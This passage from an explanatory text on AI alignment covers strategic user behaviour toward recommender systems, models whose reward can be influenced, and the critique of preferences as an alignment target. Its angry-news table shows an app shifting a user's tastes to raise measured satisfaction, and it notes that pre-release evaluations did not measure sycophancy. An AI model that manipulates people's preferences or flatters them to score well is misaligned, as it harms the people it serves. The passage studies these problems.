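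Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for strategic behaviour with 750 people and a custom music player. They told groups different things about how the player's algorithm learned, while controlling which songs it played. People who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who heard that it mainly used listening time. People who expected personal recommendations afterwards also behaved differently from those who did not.

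Pressing "like" more often isn't necessarily misleading, since people may express their tastes more clearly when they think it matters. But nearly half the participants said they acted strategically on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too many of them, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

Data collected under one algorithm may therefore poorly predict what people will do under another. If the walker learns that the app records her bakery stops, she might leave her phone at the office when she goes to buy cake. In an assistance game, strategic behaviour can help the machine, as it did with the paperclips and staples, but only if the machine's model of the person accounts for it.

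### Systems that change what people want

A system can also change the preferences it is trying to measure. Suppose a woman gets 6 units a day from calm news and 4 from angry news. After a week of angry news, her tastes change, so that angry news is worth 9 to her and calm news only 2. An app can show her one kind or the other for 30 days:

| Whose tastes count | Calm news | Angry news |
|---|---|---|
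| Hers at the start | 180 | 120 |
| Hers on each day | 180 | 235 |
| Hers after the change | 60 | 270 |

An app that maximises her satisfaction on each day will show her angry news, even though she would have rejected this plan at the start. This can happen without any intent to manipulate her, because changing her tastes is the best way to raise her total satisfaction. Judging everything by her original tastes would prevent this, but it would also count against an app that helped her learn to love opera.

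In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues extended the MDP so that the person's reward function can change over time and the machine's actions can affect it. They compared eight definitions of what it would mean for a machine to serve such a person. Each one either allowed influence that seems undesirable or made the machine too cautious to be useful.

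It is less clear how much real systems change people's preferences. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking algorithms influence which accounts people follow, so over time even a feed of recent posts reflects the algorithm's earlier influence. But they cite Guess and colleagues (2023), who found that the Facebook and Instagram algorithms had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

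### The objection to preferences as a target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also from 2024, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of someone's preferences would be the wrong objective, because preferences leave out much of what people value and why. A reward function, for example, treats the walker's taste for quiet and her promise to visit a friend as amounts of the same thing. People may also have no settled view of how to trade one value against another, in which case there is no exact number to infer.

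They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on. A good navigation app would give honest travel times and warn about closed paths, whether or not its users rewarded it.

A defender of preference inference could reply that the app still has to choose a route, and so has to weigh quiet against speed. It seems better to learn that weighting from the walker than to leave it to the programmer. The app also can't work out from a standard of honesty whether she is going to the station or the pharmacy. And to find out which standards people would accept, someone has to ask or observe them, which brings back many of the same problems of inference.

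The two approaches can work together, with standards limiting what a machine may do to satisfy the preferences it infers. OpenAI already had such a standard in April 2025. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations specifically measured whether the model complied.
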